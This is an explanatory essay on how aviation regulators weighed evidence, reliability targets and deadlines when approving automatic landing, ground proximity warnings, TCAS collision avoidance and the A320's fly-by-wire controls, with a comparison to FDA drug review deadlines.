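At about 70 feet, the system begins to reduce power and raise the nose. This maneuver, the flare, slows the descent before touchdown. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground, H. Under the rule Taylor described, the autopilot keeps H + k(dH/dt) at zero, where k is a constant, so the rate of descent is always H/k. Pilots landing by eye followed a similar curve with k at about 1.5 seconds, but the automatic system worked best at about 4.5 seconds. With that value, an aircraft descends at 10 feet per second at a height of 45 feet. At 9 feet, it descends at 2 feet per second, which Taylor considered safe for touchdown. Because this curve never quite reaches the ground, the system has to aim slightly below the runway.

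Just before touchdown, the autopilot removes any correction for crosswind so that the wheels point along the runway. As the aircraft slows down on the runway, the autopilot can keep steering by the localizer beam. Other aircraft taxiing nearby can disturb the beam, so controllers have to keep them away from it, which reduces the number of flights a busy airport can handle.

Regulators sort these landings into categories. The decision height is the height by which the pilot must see the runway or climb away, and the runway visual range is how far the pilot can see along it. Ferrier gives these limits:

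| Category | Decision height | Minimum runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 550 m |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 350 m |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet | 200 m |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet | 50 m |
| IIIC | None | None |

The visibility limits have changed a little over time. *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft* (Saul and Wilson, 1963) gave 400 meters as the minimum visibility for Category II.

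### One fatal accident in ten million landings

BEA and BOAC placed contracts for automatic landing equipment in 1959, before Britain had a standard for it. The Air Registration Board, which judged the airworthiness of British civil aircraft, then had to decide how reliable the equipment should be. Howard and G. S. Bishop wrote a paper on this question for one of the board's committees in March 1960 (cited in Howard, *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*, 1992). The board issued a working document on its requirements in 1961. Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* gives the limit as less than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings.

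A common explanation of the figure is that it was meant to make automatic landing safer than landing by hand. If about one manual landing in a million ended in a fatal accident, the board was asking for a tenfold improvement. BEA, BOAC and the manufacturers all helped BLEU and the board define the requirements, so the airlines could easily have argued that a machine as safe as a pilot was good enough. The standard was still very strict.

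Proving that a system met the target of one fatal accident in 10 million landings would have taken 30 million landings without one, more than anyone could fly. By 1980 the Trident fleet had made a little over 50,000 automatic landings in service. Even if none had ended in a fatal accident, they would only have shown that the rate was below about one in 17,000, which is about 600 times the target rate.

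Engineers used redundancy to make the automatic landing systems on the Trident and the VC10 fail-operational, meaning they were designed to complete the landing after a single failure. The Trident had three autopilot channels working at once, and the system disconnected any channel whose output differed from the other two. The VC10 had two autopilots, each with its own monitor, and control passed to the second if the first failed.

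Suppose each channel fails once every 1,000 hours on average. Throndsen, in *Lockheed L-1011 Avionic Flight Control Redundant Systems*, reported roughly this rate in airline service for each channel of the yaw control system on the L-1011, an American airliner of the 1970s. If the critical part of the landing lasts 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour, the chance that a given channel fails during it is 1 in 120,000. If every such failure in fog caused a fatal crash, the risk with a single-channel system would be about 80 times the limit.

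Three channels form three pairs, so the chance that two fail in the same 30 seconds is about 3 × (1/120,000)², or 2 in ten billion. This is nearly 500 times better than the target. The failure rates in this calculation are also practical to measure, because a channel that fails every 1,000 hours will fail several times in a few thousand hours of testing.

### What the calculation leaves out

The multiplication assumes that the channels fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket. On its first flight, in 1996, its guidance computer shut down when the software produced a number too big for it to handle, and the identical backup did the same a few milliseconds later.

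Lumsden reports a similar weakness in the VC10, whose two autopilots had separate power supplies and circuits but did not always fail independently. When the first autopilot disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step with it, and the jolt as control changed over made the second disconnect too.

Even a slight dependence between channels greatly raises the chance of losing two. In the example, a three-channel system loses one channel during about one landing in 40,000. If one in a hundred of those failures also disables a second channel, the chance of losing two is one in four million. That is more than twice the target and about 1,200 times the chance for independent channels.

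Hidden faults are just as serious. The figure of 2 in ten billion holds only if all three channels are working when the critical 30 seconds begin. If a channel can fail unnoticed at any time during a two-hour flight, the chance that one of the three has already failed is about 0.006. The chance that one of the remaining two then fails during the landing is 1 in 60,000. The product is one in ten million, which is all the risk that the target allows. The safety of the system therefore depends heavily on monitors and on checks before the approach.

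Monitors can fail too. Osder had seen monitors that were more complex than the devices they monitored, and pointed out that a safer system could therefore be less reliable. The early Trident system often disconnected channels that had nothing wrong with them. Engineers fixed this by letting the channels differ by a controlled amount before the system counted the difference as a fault. All three channels also followed the same localizer beam, so adding autopilots could not make up for a bad signal from the ground.

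### Approval in stages

Ferrier writes that full approval would probably take longer than the airlines were willing to wait, so the system's developers proposed certifying it in steps. An airline could start using the equipment in conditions where the pilot would still see the runway in good time, then get permission to land in worse visibility as the evidence improved. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted these steps as categories in 1965. If Ferrier is right, demand changed the scope and timing of approval without raising the accident limit.

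However, he was writing some 60 years later, and the engineers also had a technical reason for going in steps. Saul and Wilson of the Douglas Aircraft Company argued in 1963 that Category II service would provide figures for accuracy and reliability. Engineers could use these to decide what changes, if any, Category III needed, and pilots would get to know the equipment.

Some of this experience came from passenger flights. At first, the autopilot controlled only the flare, while the pilot, who had already seen the runway, steered by hand. In 1965 a Trident flying from Paris to Heathrow made the first fully automatic landing on a scheduled passenger service. The Trident received approval for Category II on 7 February 1968. On 28 December that year, the French Sud Aviation Caravelle became the first airliner approved for Category III. The Trident reached Category IIIA in May 1972 and IIIB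 in 1975, sixteen years after BEA's contract.

The British authorities had an obvious excuse to give way to demand once the Caravelle was approved, but BEA, the airline with the most to gain, still waited more than three years. That delay is hard to reconcile with a British regulator in a hurry to satisfy BEA. It does not show that the French standard was lower, because the two aircraft had different equipment.

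Regulators could extend approval as experience grew because Category II landings produced much of the evidence needed to approve Category III landings, at far less risk. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) explains that a Trident captain had to be able to see the runway from at least 100 feet to monitor the rest of the landing and take over if the autopilot failed. Meanwhile, the Tridents' flight data recorders gathered evidence for the next approval.

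Engineers could learn from every landing, not just from crashes, by measuring how far the aircraft was from where it should have been. In Taylor's early results, the probable error over 100 recorded approaches was 16 yards, so half the approaches should have been within 16 yards of the centerline. If the errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 24 yards. If touchdowns were no more accurate than these approaches, about one in 30 would have missed a runway 100 yards wide, like the one BLEU later used at Bedford. For only one in ten million to miss it, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 9 yards.

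A few hundred landings are enough to measure a standard deviation, but not to show that very large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies, because gusts or a distorted beam might make such errors more common. Thousands of landings at different airports and in different winds are a better test, though still far fewer than 30 million.

The evidence for the VC10 did not improve enough for Category III. The third aircraft in its test program floated too far down the runway before touching down, so the engineers had to reprogram the flare computer. BOAC needed its aircraft for the summer timetable, which delayed further test flights until the following winter and slowed the approval. The VC10 was certified for Category II in 1969, and BOAC hoped to reach Category IIIA by January 1971. By then its autopilots were very accurate, with errors at a height of 150 feet measured in inches, but they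 still disconnected too often for Category III.

In 1973 British Airways, BOAC's successor, judged the program unviable, removed the equipment and went back to Category I. Lumsden thinks one main reason was almost certainly that the VC10's routes seldom required automatic landing. The Trident had also suffered from unnecessary disconnections, but BEA had good reason to keep paying for improvements. Demand seems to have determined how much each airline would spend to meet the standard, but there is little sign that it changed the standard.

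Later aircraft benefited from this work. The American regulator certified the L-1011 in April 1972 and approved it for Category IIIA landings at the same time. Before landing in fog, each airline still had to show the regulator that it could operate and maintain the system. Throndsen reported that one airline had done so by the time the fleet had made about 80,000 flights. He also acknowledged that there was not yet enough service experience to verify how often the full system would be available.

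Early automatic landings were sometimes hard, and Ferrier links them to fatigue cracks that inspectors found in the wing spars of some Tridents in the 1970s. The airline scrapped those aircraft instead of repairing them. The accident target would not have revealed this damage as it built up, because the target covered only fatal accidents per landing.

### The campaign for simpler equipment

The better evidence for a lower standard comes from the 1970s, when many in aviation wanted to relax the rule that landing with less than 400 meters of visibility required a fail-operational system. They proposed allowing fail-passive autopilots, which disconnect safely after a failure and leave the pilot in control. They argued that the rule was nearly ten years old and that engineers had since learned a great deal about fog, runway lighting and avionics. They also expected to gain financially, because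 aircraft already in service would be able to land in lower visibility and keep to their timetables.

On the L-1011, a fail-operational landing required four computing channels and two servos (the devices that move the controls) for each axis of motion, while a fail-passive landing required two or three channels and one servo.

Regulators eventually agreed to part of this. Tom Imrich, who had worked on Category III at the FAA and later became a Boeing test pilot, described the result in AeroSafety World (2007). Fail-passive autopilots and head-up displays, which project guidance into the pilot's view, gained "more limited" Category III capability on aircraft where a fail-operational system "was not economically viable". Cost therefore influenced how much equipment the authorities required.

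With a fail-operational system, the crew can continue without seeing the runway once the aircraft is below its alert height, which was 100 feet for U.S. airlines flying the L-1011. The crew climbs away if something fails above that height, but the system can still complete the landing if the failure happens below it. With a fail-passive system, the pilot must be able to see enough of the runway by a decision height, typically 50 feet, to take over. Fail-passive aircraft therefore generally need Category IIIA visibility, while the best fail-operational systems can land with about 75 meters of visibility.

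Simpler equipment can still meet the old target if pilots recover from nearly all of its failures. Suppose an aircraft takes ten seconds to descend the last 50 feet, and a failure in either of two channels disconnects the autopilot. If each channel fails once every 1,000 hours, the autopilot will disconnect during those ten seconds on about one landing in 180,000. Fatal accidents would then stay below one in ten million landings only if no more than about one in 56 of these disconnections ended in a fatal crash.

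This target is much easier to test than the original one. By the rule of three, about 170 successful recoveries without a failure would support it, and airlines can run that many in a simulator. But pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. A pilot whose autopilot has worked on every previous landing may react more slowly, and the simulator may not reproduce the view through real fog. The evidence for the simpler system therefore depends more on assumptions about how pilots will react.

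The skeptics are right that commercial demand helped to relax the equipment requirement. Imrich's account does not support the stronger claim that regulators accepted more fatal accidents, since they required better visibility in exchange and gave the pilot a larger part in the landing. This was closer to the FAA's original position. In the early 1960s it favored better displays for a pilot who stayed in control, until tests of BLEU's system on an FAA aircraft persuaded it to support automatic landing. In 1989 Alaska Airlines became the first airline to land a passenger jet by hand in Category III fog, using a head-up display.

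Current American guidance still requires stronger evidence for wider permission. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, manufacturers can keep installing systems approved under older criteria, even in future versions of the same aircraft. They must meet the new criteria to get any of the additional permissions the new guidance offers.

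## What fixed deadlines did to ground and collision warning systems

Regulators could let automatic landing mature slowly because an airline without it diverted its flights in fog. Warning devices were harder to postpone because, after a bad crash, legislators wanted every airliner to carry one by a fixed date, and any delay left passengers flying without one for longer.

### One year to fit a ground warning

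A ground proximity warning system (GPWS) measures an aircraft's height with a radio altimeter and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is descending too fast or the ground is rising toward it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Implementing TCAS* describes how the FAA came to require it in December 1974, after pressure from Congress and a series of accidents in which crews had flown into the ground. Airlines had one year to equip their fleets.

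The technology was mature enough to work, but at first it gave so many false alarms that pilots lost confidence in it. The FAA extended the deadline by six months, and some airlines still did not comply until the end of 1976. Even so, the rate of these crashes fell steeply. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the remaining crashes involved pilots who had ignored the warning or turned it off.

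In the 1978 crash at Pensacola, Florida, the flight engineer had switched off the ground proximity warning system (GPWS). The FAA's manager for TCAS, the collision avoidance system that came next, blamed pilots' loss of confidence in GPWS, according to *Users Differ in Views of Collision Avoidance System and Cite Problems* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress. Engineers later removed nearly all the false and nuisance alarms, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1993) by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents.

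GPWS is a good example for critics of slow approval. The deadline put an irritating device into cockpits before its makers had finished adjusting it, but the device probably still saved many lives. It helped that each unit worked alone, so a false alarm might make one crew climb unnecessarily but wouldn't set off equipment on other aircraft.

### How TCAS II decides to warn

TCAS II depends much more on what other aircraft do. It calculates the distance to another aircraft from the delay before that aircraft's transponder replies, and the closing speed from a series of replies. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. For example, two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. When they are 7.5 nautical miles apart, they have 30 seconds left.

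The system first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction about climbing or descending. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* gives the original thresholds for this instruction as 20 seconds before closest approach for aircraft below 2,500 feet, 25 seconds up to about 10,000 feet, and 30 seconds above that. The system also checks whether the two aircraft will be close in height, so the other aircraft's transponder has to report its altitude. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

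The warning has to come early enough for pilots to act on it. The NTSB says the design allows pilots five seconds to recognize the instruction and three more to establish the climb or descent. A 25-second warning therefore leaves 17 seconds, in which an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute would gain about 425 feet. A shorter warning would cause fewer unnecessary alerts but leave less room to escape.

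### From Cerritos to a date in law

The FAA originally planned to have TCAS II available nationwide by mid-1985 at the latest, according to GAO's *FAA's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. By early 1988 it expected the first commercial units in 1990. GAO's *FAA's Role in Developing a Mid-Air Collision-Avoidance System* reported in September 1986 that some TCAS program officials partly blamed the FAA for the delay. They told auditors that the agency had become overly cautious about certification because it was both developing and judging the system. The FAA also worried that it might be liable if a defect in TCAS caused a collision.

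On 31 August 1986 a light aircraft and an Aeroméxico airliner collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people. Howson (1992), in *TCAS II*, a report on a British trial of the system, writes that this accident and a 1978 collision over San Diego created considerable pressure for a working device. The pressure began before Cerritos, since he also writes that British officials had noticed very strong political pressure in the United States in 1985.

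In August 1987 the FAA proposed requiring airlines to carry TCAS, which it had not required before. That December, Congress set deadlines of 1989 for certification and 1991 for installation. The FAA told Congress that it would be extremely difficult to certify every design on every type of aircraft within 18 months. FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) explains that the agency decided it would comply with the law if airlines installed the equipment within the full 48 months.

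That rule, published in January 1989, kept the 1991 date, as the law required. Twelve of the 70 commenters had asked for four to seven years. Only one, a state government representative, wanted the equipment sooner than the FAA had proposed. Most commenters also wanted the FAA to wait for the results of airline trials. The FAA replied that any fundamental problem would have shown up early in the trials.

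The FAA's economic case for the rule was weak. The agency estimated that large airliners would have between two and seven midair collisions over 15 years, and that preventing them would be worth between $207 million and $724 million, or about $103 million per collision. Fitting and running TCAS II would cost about $563 million, so the equipment would have to prevent more than five collisions to pay for itself, but large airliners had been in only two over the previous 15 years.

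The result of the FAA's analysis depends on the dollar value it assigned to each life, and traffic was growing. Any collisions avoided would also be partly due to a requirement that more aircraft report their altitude. But the FAA wrote that its analysis was not meant to justify the rule, because Congress had already required TCAS II by law and set the deadline.

### Why a distant deadline left little time to learn

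In the second half of 1988, people in aviation began to question whether the schedule was safe. A Senate subcommittee asked for a review, which became the Office of Technology Assessment's *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989). Ulf Gustafsson, an engineer at United Airlines, told a workshop for the review that he would like a good collision avoidance system "tomorrow" but could not support the 1991 deadline.

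The review found that the share of the fleet with TCAS II might jump from less than 10% to more than 80% within 12 months, partly because airlines had good reasons to wait. They could install the wiring early and put off buying the units, which were easier to fit, until late 1991. Waiting would delay the expense and make an airline less likely to buy a version that soon needed changes. But if every airline waited, nobody would find out what changes the system needed. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that buying on this schedule would effectively eliminate the benefits of an evaluation program.

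Trials on a few aircraft could not replace experience with TCAS in wider use. A pilot who follows a TCAS instruction may fly toward a third aircraft or surprise a controller, and these risks matter much more when most aircraft carry the system. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* recommended equipping 15% to 30% of the fleet, or about 600 to 1,200 aircraft, during 1990. That would be enough to show how TCAS II affected air traffic, and would still leave time to change the units before most airlines had bought theirs.

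Meeting the deadline also competed with other safety work. Airlines needed about 1,000 more technicians, and the same technicians had to install equipment that warned of windshear, a sudden change in wind that can force an aircraft down during takeoff or landing. Large jets underwent heavy maintenance only about once every four years, so with roughly two years for installation, airlines would have to take about half the fleet out of service just for this work. Some airlines told the Office of Technology Assessment that they planned to reduce discretionary maintenance and seek exemptions from other requirements, such as modifications to aging aircraft.

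Congress responded with *Public Law 101-236* (1989), which the president signed that December. The law let the FAA extend the deadline by up to two years if this was necessary for a "safe and orderly transition" or for other safety reasons. It also required a one-year evaluation of TCAS II in service, starting by the end of 1990, and required the FAA to consider changing the windshear schedule to fit.

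The FAA used this power in April 1990, requiring airlines to install TCAS II on 20% of their aircraft by the end of 1990 and on the rest in stages by the end of 1993. By the end of 1991, 48% of the aircraft had it, according to GAO. Unlike a simple extension, the intermediate targets kept airlines from all waiting until the last year.

The extension also increased the risk of a collision. If the original deadline would have put TCAS II on every aircraft, and the extension left half the fleet without it for two years, then with two collisions every 15 years and equipment that prevented 58% of them, the expected number of additional collisions is (2/15) × 2 × 0.5 × 0.58. That is about 0.08, or roughly one chance in 13 of a collision that could kill more than a hundred people. The figure is probably too high, because airlines kept installing units during those two years and some would have missed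 the original deadline. Even so, the added risk was real, and it was worth taking only if the evaluation led to a better system.

### The tests that the FAA and industry skipped

GAO's 1992 report provides the best evidence that the deadline reduced safety work. The FAA had found the unnecessary alerts during flight tests, before airlines installed the system widely. After users complained, the FAA and the industry decided not to run further tests to find out how serious the problem was, because Congress required TCAS on the whole fleet by the end of 1991 and had not yet allowed an extension.

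They instead let pilots turn off the climb and descend instructions during final approach and in some other situations. This did not solve the problem, because some airlines required their pilots to leave the instructions on throughout the flight. With the instructions off, pilots still heard repeated traffic warnings about aircraft a safe distance away.

This is much stronger evidence than a tight schedule alone, because it connects the deadline to a decision to collect less evidence. It doesn't show that the FAA approved a system it thought unsafe. The FAA's program manager said the tests had adequately established safety, but acknowledged that more testing might have shown how much the alerts mattered. Some effects on air traffic would have been hard to find in any test with only a few aircraft.

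GAO also criticized the FAA for writing the collision avoidance requirements in pseudocode, a detailed notation similar to a programming language. Pseudocode helped three manufacturers build units that could coordinate with one another, but pilots and controllers could not easily read it to check whether the system would do what they needed. It is harder to blame the deadline for this choice, because the first TCAS II standard dates from 1983, four years before the law.

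### A thousand alerts for each real threat

From June 1990 to October 1991, the FAA collected questionnaires from about 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers. The respondents reported 359 unnecessary advisories while pilots were following normal air traffic procedures, 86 altitude changes of more than 1,000 feet, and 30 cases in which pilots had needlessly abandoned an approach. But a contractor checked 23 of the large altitude changes and found that only five were over 1,000 feet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1992).

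Many unnecessary alerts involved aircraft that were about to level off. In an example that the Flight Safety Foundation published, one airliner is flying level while another climbs toward it at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second, and will stop 1,000 feet below. The climbing aircraft starts to level off when it is 1,780 feet below the other. At 1,500 feet below, TCAS issues an instruction to the crew of the level aircraft, because at 50 feet per second the two aircraft would meet in 30 seconds. The software does not detect that the climbing aircraft is leveling off until the gap is 1,150 feet. By then the crew of the level aircraft may have started an unnecessary climb.

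Even a fairly accurate system will produce mostly unnecessary alerts when real threats are rare. In the British trial, Howson estimated one resolution advisory per 108 flight hours. In a 1983 study, the MITRE Corporation, an FAA contractor, estimated the risk of a near midair collision at one in 100,000 hours. According to GAO, MITRE defined a near midair collision as aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. With one real threat per 100,000 hours and one false alert per 100 hours, pilots would get 1,000 false alerts for each true one.

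The British rate came from only four advisories, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one every 40 hours to one every 400. Even the lowest rate implies about 250 advisories for each near collision. United's trial had 68 advisories in 2,066 hours, or one every 30 hours, which implies more than 3,000 for each near collision. Not all of these were useless, because an instruction can be sensible even if the aircraft would have missed each other by more than 100 feet. But a pilot who had followed dozens of advisories without seeing a near collision would have reason to doubt the next one.

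Pilots still liked TCAS. A representative of their union told GAO that they would revolt if anyone removed it from the cockpit. But the controllers' union thought TCAS had so far made flying less safe, and wanted pilots to use only the traffic advisories until engineers fixed the problems.

A pilot who climbed to avoid another aircraft might prevent a collision, but the controller saw an aircraft suddenly leave its assigned altitude and perhaps approach a third aircraft. Mellone and Frank (1993), in *The U.S. Air Traffic Control System Wrestles with the Influence of TCAS*, studied 174 incident reports from pilots and controllers. The average altitude change was 628 feet, but the designers had expected 200 to 300. Since controllers often keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically, a change that large uses up most of the gap. In 93 reports, the pilot told the controller only after responding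 to the alert.

These were voluntary reports, and people are more likely to report a dramatic event than a routine one, so typical altitude changes may have been smaller. The sample also included many near collisions that TCAS appeared to have prevented. Mellone and Frank concluded that the system had definitely made flying safer, but that neither pilots nor controllers had received adequate training for it.

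### Whether to install the correction early

The FAA planned to change the software in March 1992 to reduce unnecessary alerts, although it would not finish checking the complete system until the end of the year. The change would shorten warnings at low altitude by a fifth or more. Pilots would still need eight seconds to react and start climbing, so all the lost time would come out of the climb. A 20-second warning leaves 12 seconds to climb, enough to gain about 300 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. Shortening the warning by four seconds reduces the gain to 200 feet.

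Boeing, two of the three TCAS manufacturers and some members of an industry review group wanted the FAA to finish its checks first. The FAA, the controllers' union and the third manufacturer thought waiting was more dangerous, because pilots were already ignoring TCAS or turning it off. GAO saw no clear-cut answer. A known defect in a system already in use had created demand for a quick correction, just as the accidents had created demand for the system itself.

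This time the FAA postponed the change so that the review group could examine its simulations and safety study. It also tested a modified unit in flight against another aircraft. Mead told Congress in *Additional Actions Needed for Three Safety Programs* (1992) that the dispute seemed to be dying down, although controllers were still worried. By June 1992 about 65% of the aircraft had TCAS II, and the FAA expected airlines to meet the 1993 deadline.

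The corrected software, version 6.04, became available in late 1992. Researchers expected one of its changes to remove about 80% of the false alarms from aircraft leveling off, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A further revision, which the FAA required by the end of 1994, corrected a different fault. If two aircraft with TCAS, one climbing and one descending, meant to level off 1,000 feet apart, the system could tell both crews to continue through each other's altitude.

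### How much safer TCAS made flying

The most common early estimate, from the MITRE study, was that TCAS II would reduce the risk of a near midair collision by 58%, from one in 100,000 flight hours to one in 236,000. GAO repeated the figure in 1988 but did not check the study or its assumptions.

Much of the remaining risk came from aircraft that did not report their altitude, since TCAS cannot recommend a climb or descent without it. MITRE estimated that if every aircraft without TCAS had to report its altitude, the reduction in near collisions would be almost 95%, leaving one in 1.9 million hours. The 1987 law also required the FAA to expand altitude reporting. Much of the benefit expected from TCAS therefore depended on this cheaper, less conspicuous requirement.

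Later researchers used the risk ratio, which is the risk with TCAS divided by the risk without it. A report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped develop the system, gives a ratio of about 12% for encounters with aircraft that lack TCAS, a risk reduction of about 88%. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 58% to show improvement, because the studies used different encounters and assumptions. The same report found one encounter per 61 flight hours in American airspace, while European studies had found one per 432 hours.

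All these figures come from models, because real collisions are too rare to provide reliable statistics. By March 1993, aircraft with TCAS had flown more than five million hours. The NTSB noted that several pilots believed TCAS had prevented a collision, but that no one could be certain in any particular case.

### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

The same NTSB document describes an incident that closely resembles a later disaster. On 29 March 1992 two Northwest Airlines aircraft, both with TCAS, were on crossing paths at 10,000 feet near Detroit. A controller told one crew to climb. TCAS then issued an instruction to descend to that crew and an instruction to climb to the other. The first crew's captain thought the controller's instruction took precedence, so both aircraft climbed and came closer together than they would have without TCAS.

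The NTSB warned that pilots who followed a controller instead of a coordinated TCAS instruction could cause a collision. It wanted pilots to practice responding to TCAS in simulators, because airlines were relying mainly on classroom lessons, videos and written tests. The FAA had published advice on training, but airlines did not have to follow it.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. A controller had told the Tupolev crew to descend. TCAS then issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

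The American deadline should not be blamed for this accident, which happened more than eight years after it had passed and involved a controller in Switzerland and a crew with different training. But the pressure in the 1980s had been to install equipment, and rules for how people should use it had developed more slowly. The 1987 law set a deadline for installing the device but not for teaching every pilot and controller which instruction took priority.

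TCAS can reverse its instructions if the other aircraft does the opposite of what it should, but this part of the software had weaknesses. European observations led engineers to propose a correction in 2004, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated. According to its report, such work is slow because a change that solves the problem in one kind of encounter often makes the system worse in another, so engineers must test it on very large numbers of simulated encounters.

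The correction became part of version 7.1. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, when the new version changed the vertical distance between aircraft at their closest point, it increased that distance 91% of the time. On average, the risk ratio fell only slightly, from 12.45% to 12.29%, in encounters with aircraft that lacked TCAS. That average has little bearing on Überlingen, where both aircraft had the system. European rules did not require version 7.1 on existing airliners until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

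This delay is difficult to explain by engineering alone. Congress had required nearly the whole American airline fleet to install a new and complicated system within four years, but Europe took more than three times as long to make a software correction compulsory. Equipment already in service tends to attract less political attention than a new device, even when its faults have contributed to an accident.

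### The Washington collision and the next system

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS, gave its crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but TCAS does not issue instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground. The accident renewed demand for better equipment, including ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS II.

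TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote and repeatedly adjusted. For ACAS X, engineers use a computer to work out in advance which instruction gives the best expected result in each situation, and the equipment looks up that instruction during flight. The calculation is based on how aircraft are likely to move and how undesirable collisions and unnecessary alerts are. Engineers still have to decide how many unnecessary alerts to accept in return for a lower risk of collision.

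The November 2026 agreement in Congress concerns ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's positions. Earlier experience with TCAS II matters most for low-altitude warnings. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 546 of the resolution advisories reported in the TCAS II evaluation came during arrivals and 252 during departures. There were also more than 130 reports of alerts between aircraft using parallel runways. Aircraft near a busy airport routinely fly close together, so a system that warns about more of them will also interrupt more safe approaches. If a law required part of the fleet to carry new equipment first, regulators could measure these interruptions before everyone had bought it.

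### Evidence from drug review deadlines

Aviation authorities approve too few new systems for anyone to compare rushed and unhurried approvals statistically, but drug regulators approve many more products. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency has agreed to target dates for its decisions. Carpenter, whose model of drug approval appeared earlier, and colleagues studied what happened as these dates approached.

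Carpenter and his colleagues found that drug approvals bunched together shortly before the deadlines. In 2008 they reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market or a severe new warning. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that correcting them weakened the pattern. The researchers published a correction but stood by their conclusion.

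Small errors in grouping the drugs matter because withdrawals are rare. Suppose a regulator approves 100 drugs just before a deadline and later withdraws five, and approves 200 at other times and withdraws three. The withdrawal rates are 5% and 1.5%. If two of the five withdrawn drugs belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 3% and 2.5%, and the apparent effect of the deadline would nearly disappear.

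The pattern could also arise without anyone hurrying. Reviewers may approve easy applications early and spend the whole period on difficult ones, so drugs approved just before the deadline would have more problems later. If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved just after the deadline should do at least as badly, since their reviews took even longer. If they do better, hurried decisions become a more likely cause.

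The FDA can also meet a review date by calling an application "not approvable". The FAA had no such option with TCAS, because the 1987 law required it to complete certification.

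## Whether regulators could judge the first fly-by-wire airliner

Congress gave the FAA a deadline for certifying TCAS. No law set a deadline for the Airbus A320, but European governments had helped pay for it, and airlines had ordered hundreds by the time the FAA approved it. The A320 was also harder to judge because its software moves the control surfaces, whereas a pilot can ignore a TCAS instruction.

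### How the computers fly the aircraft

On most earlier airliners, cables and rods connected the pilot's controls to the hydraulic devices that moved the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. Fly-by-wire replaces the cables and rods with electrical signals. The A320's pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers work out how far to move each surface to produce the change in flight path the pilot wants. Sensors measure the aircraft's response, and the computers adjust the surfaces again. Airbus kept mechanical controls for the rudder and tailplane trim so pilots could keep flying during a short interruption in the electronics.

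Airbus also programmed the computers to keep the aircraft within limits on speed, pitch, bank, structural load and angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. When a pilot pulls the sidestick fully back, the computers hold the aircraft just short of a stall and can command full engine thrust.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes two kinds of computer on the A320. One kind runs the more elaborate functions, and the other has simpler software. The two kinds were built by different suppliers and use different microprocessors. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which run different programs. If their results diverge, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. On one flight the air conditioning failed, and the heat disabled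 both of the more elaborate computers. The engineers cite this as a case where having a second kind was useful.

The limits depend on three units that measure airspeed and motion. If only one still works, the pilots get warnings instead of firm limits. If none work, the control surfaces follow the sidestick much as they would on a conventional aircraft.

Some of the A320's technology was familiar. Concorde had electrical controls with a full mechanical backup, and Airbus began using fly-by-wire for some flaps and spoilers on its A310 in 1983, according to Stars and Stripes (1988). But losing the electrical controls on the earlier Airbus aircraft only gave the crew more work, whereas the A320 needed its computers to work throughout the flight.

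### What depended on sales

Airbus was a distant third behind Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) describes fly-by-wire as a calculated attempt to improve that position with a lighter, more efficient aircraft. Joe Sutter, Boeing's chief engineer, thought its benefits were "way overstated" and asked whether a 1% fuel saving justified the risk. An Air France official said the A320 was 40% more fuel-efficient than the old Boeing 727s it replaced, but that figure doesn't isolate fly-by-wire's contribution, because the A320 also had newer engines and a lighter structure.

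The French government quickly supported the project, but the British Treasury feared another expensive failure. Keith Hayward explains in The Aviation Historian that British launch aid covered up to half of a manufacturer's development costs, and the manufacturer repaid the aid through a levy on sales. Britain would therefore recover its money only if airlines bought an aircraft that its own aviation authority was helping to judge. Hayward says the A320 would eventually repay all British public investment in civil aircraft since 1945.

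Northwest Airlines' large order in 1986 gave an American carrier a stake in the A320's approval too. By April 1989, Northwest had 100 A320s on order and airlines worldwide had ordered more than 640, according to a Washington Post article by Jim Beatson reprinted in RISKS Digest (1989).

### Three rules that the FAA replaced

Airbus applied for certification of the A320 in February 1984, and the aircraft first flew in February 1987. That May, Aviation Week (1987) reported that the fly-by-wire controls had passed basic flight testing. The FAA published its proposed special conditions on 19 October 1987. France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands jointly certified the aircraft in February 1988, and the FAA's final conditions took effect on 15 December.

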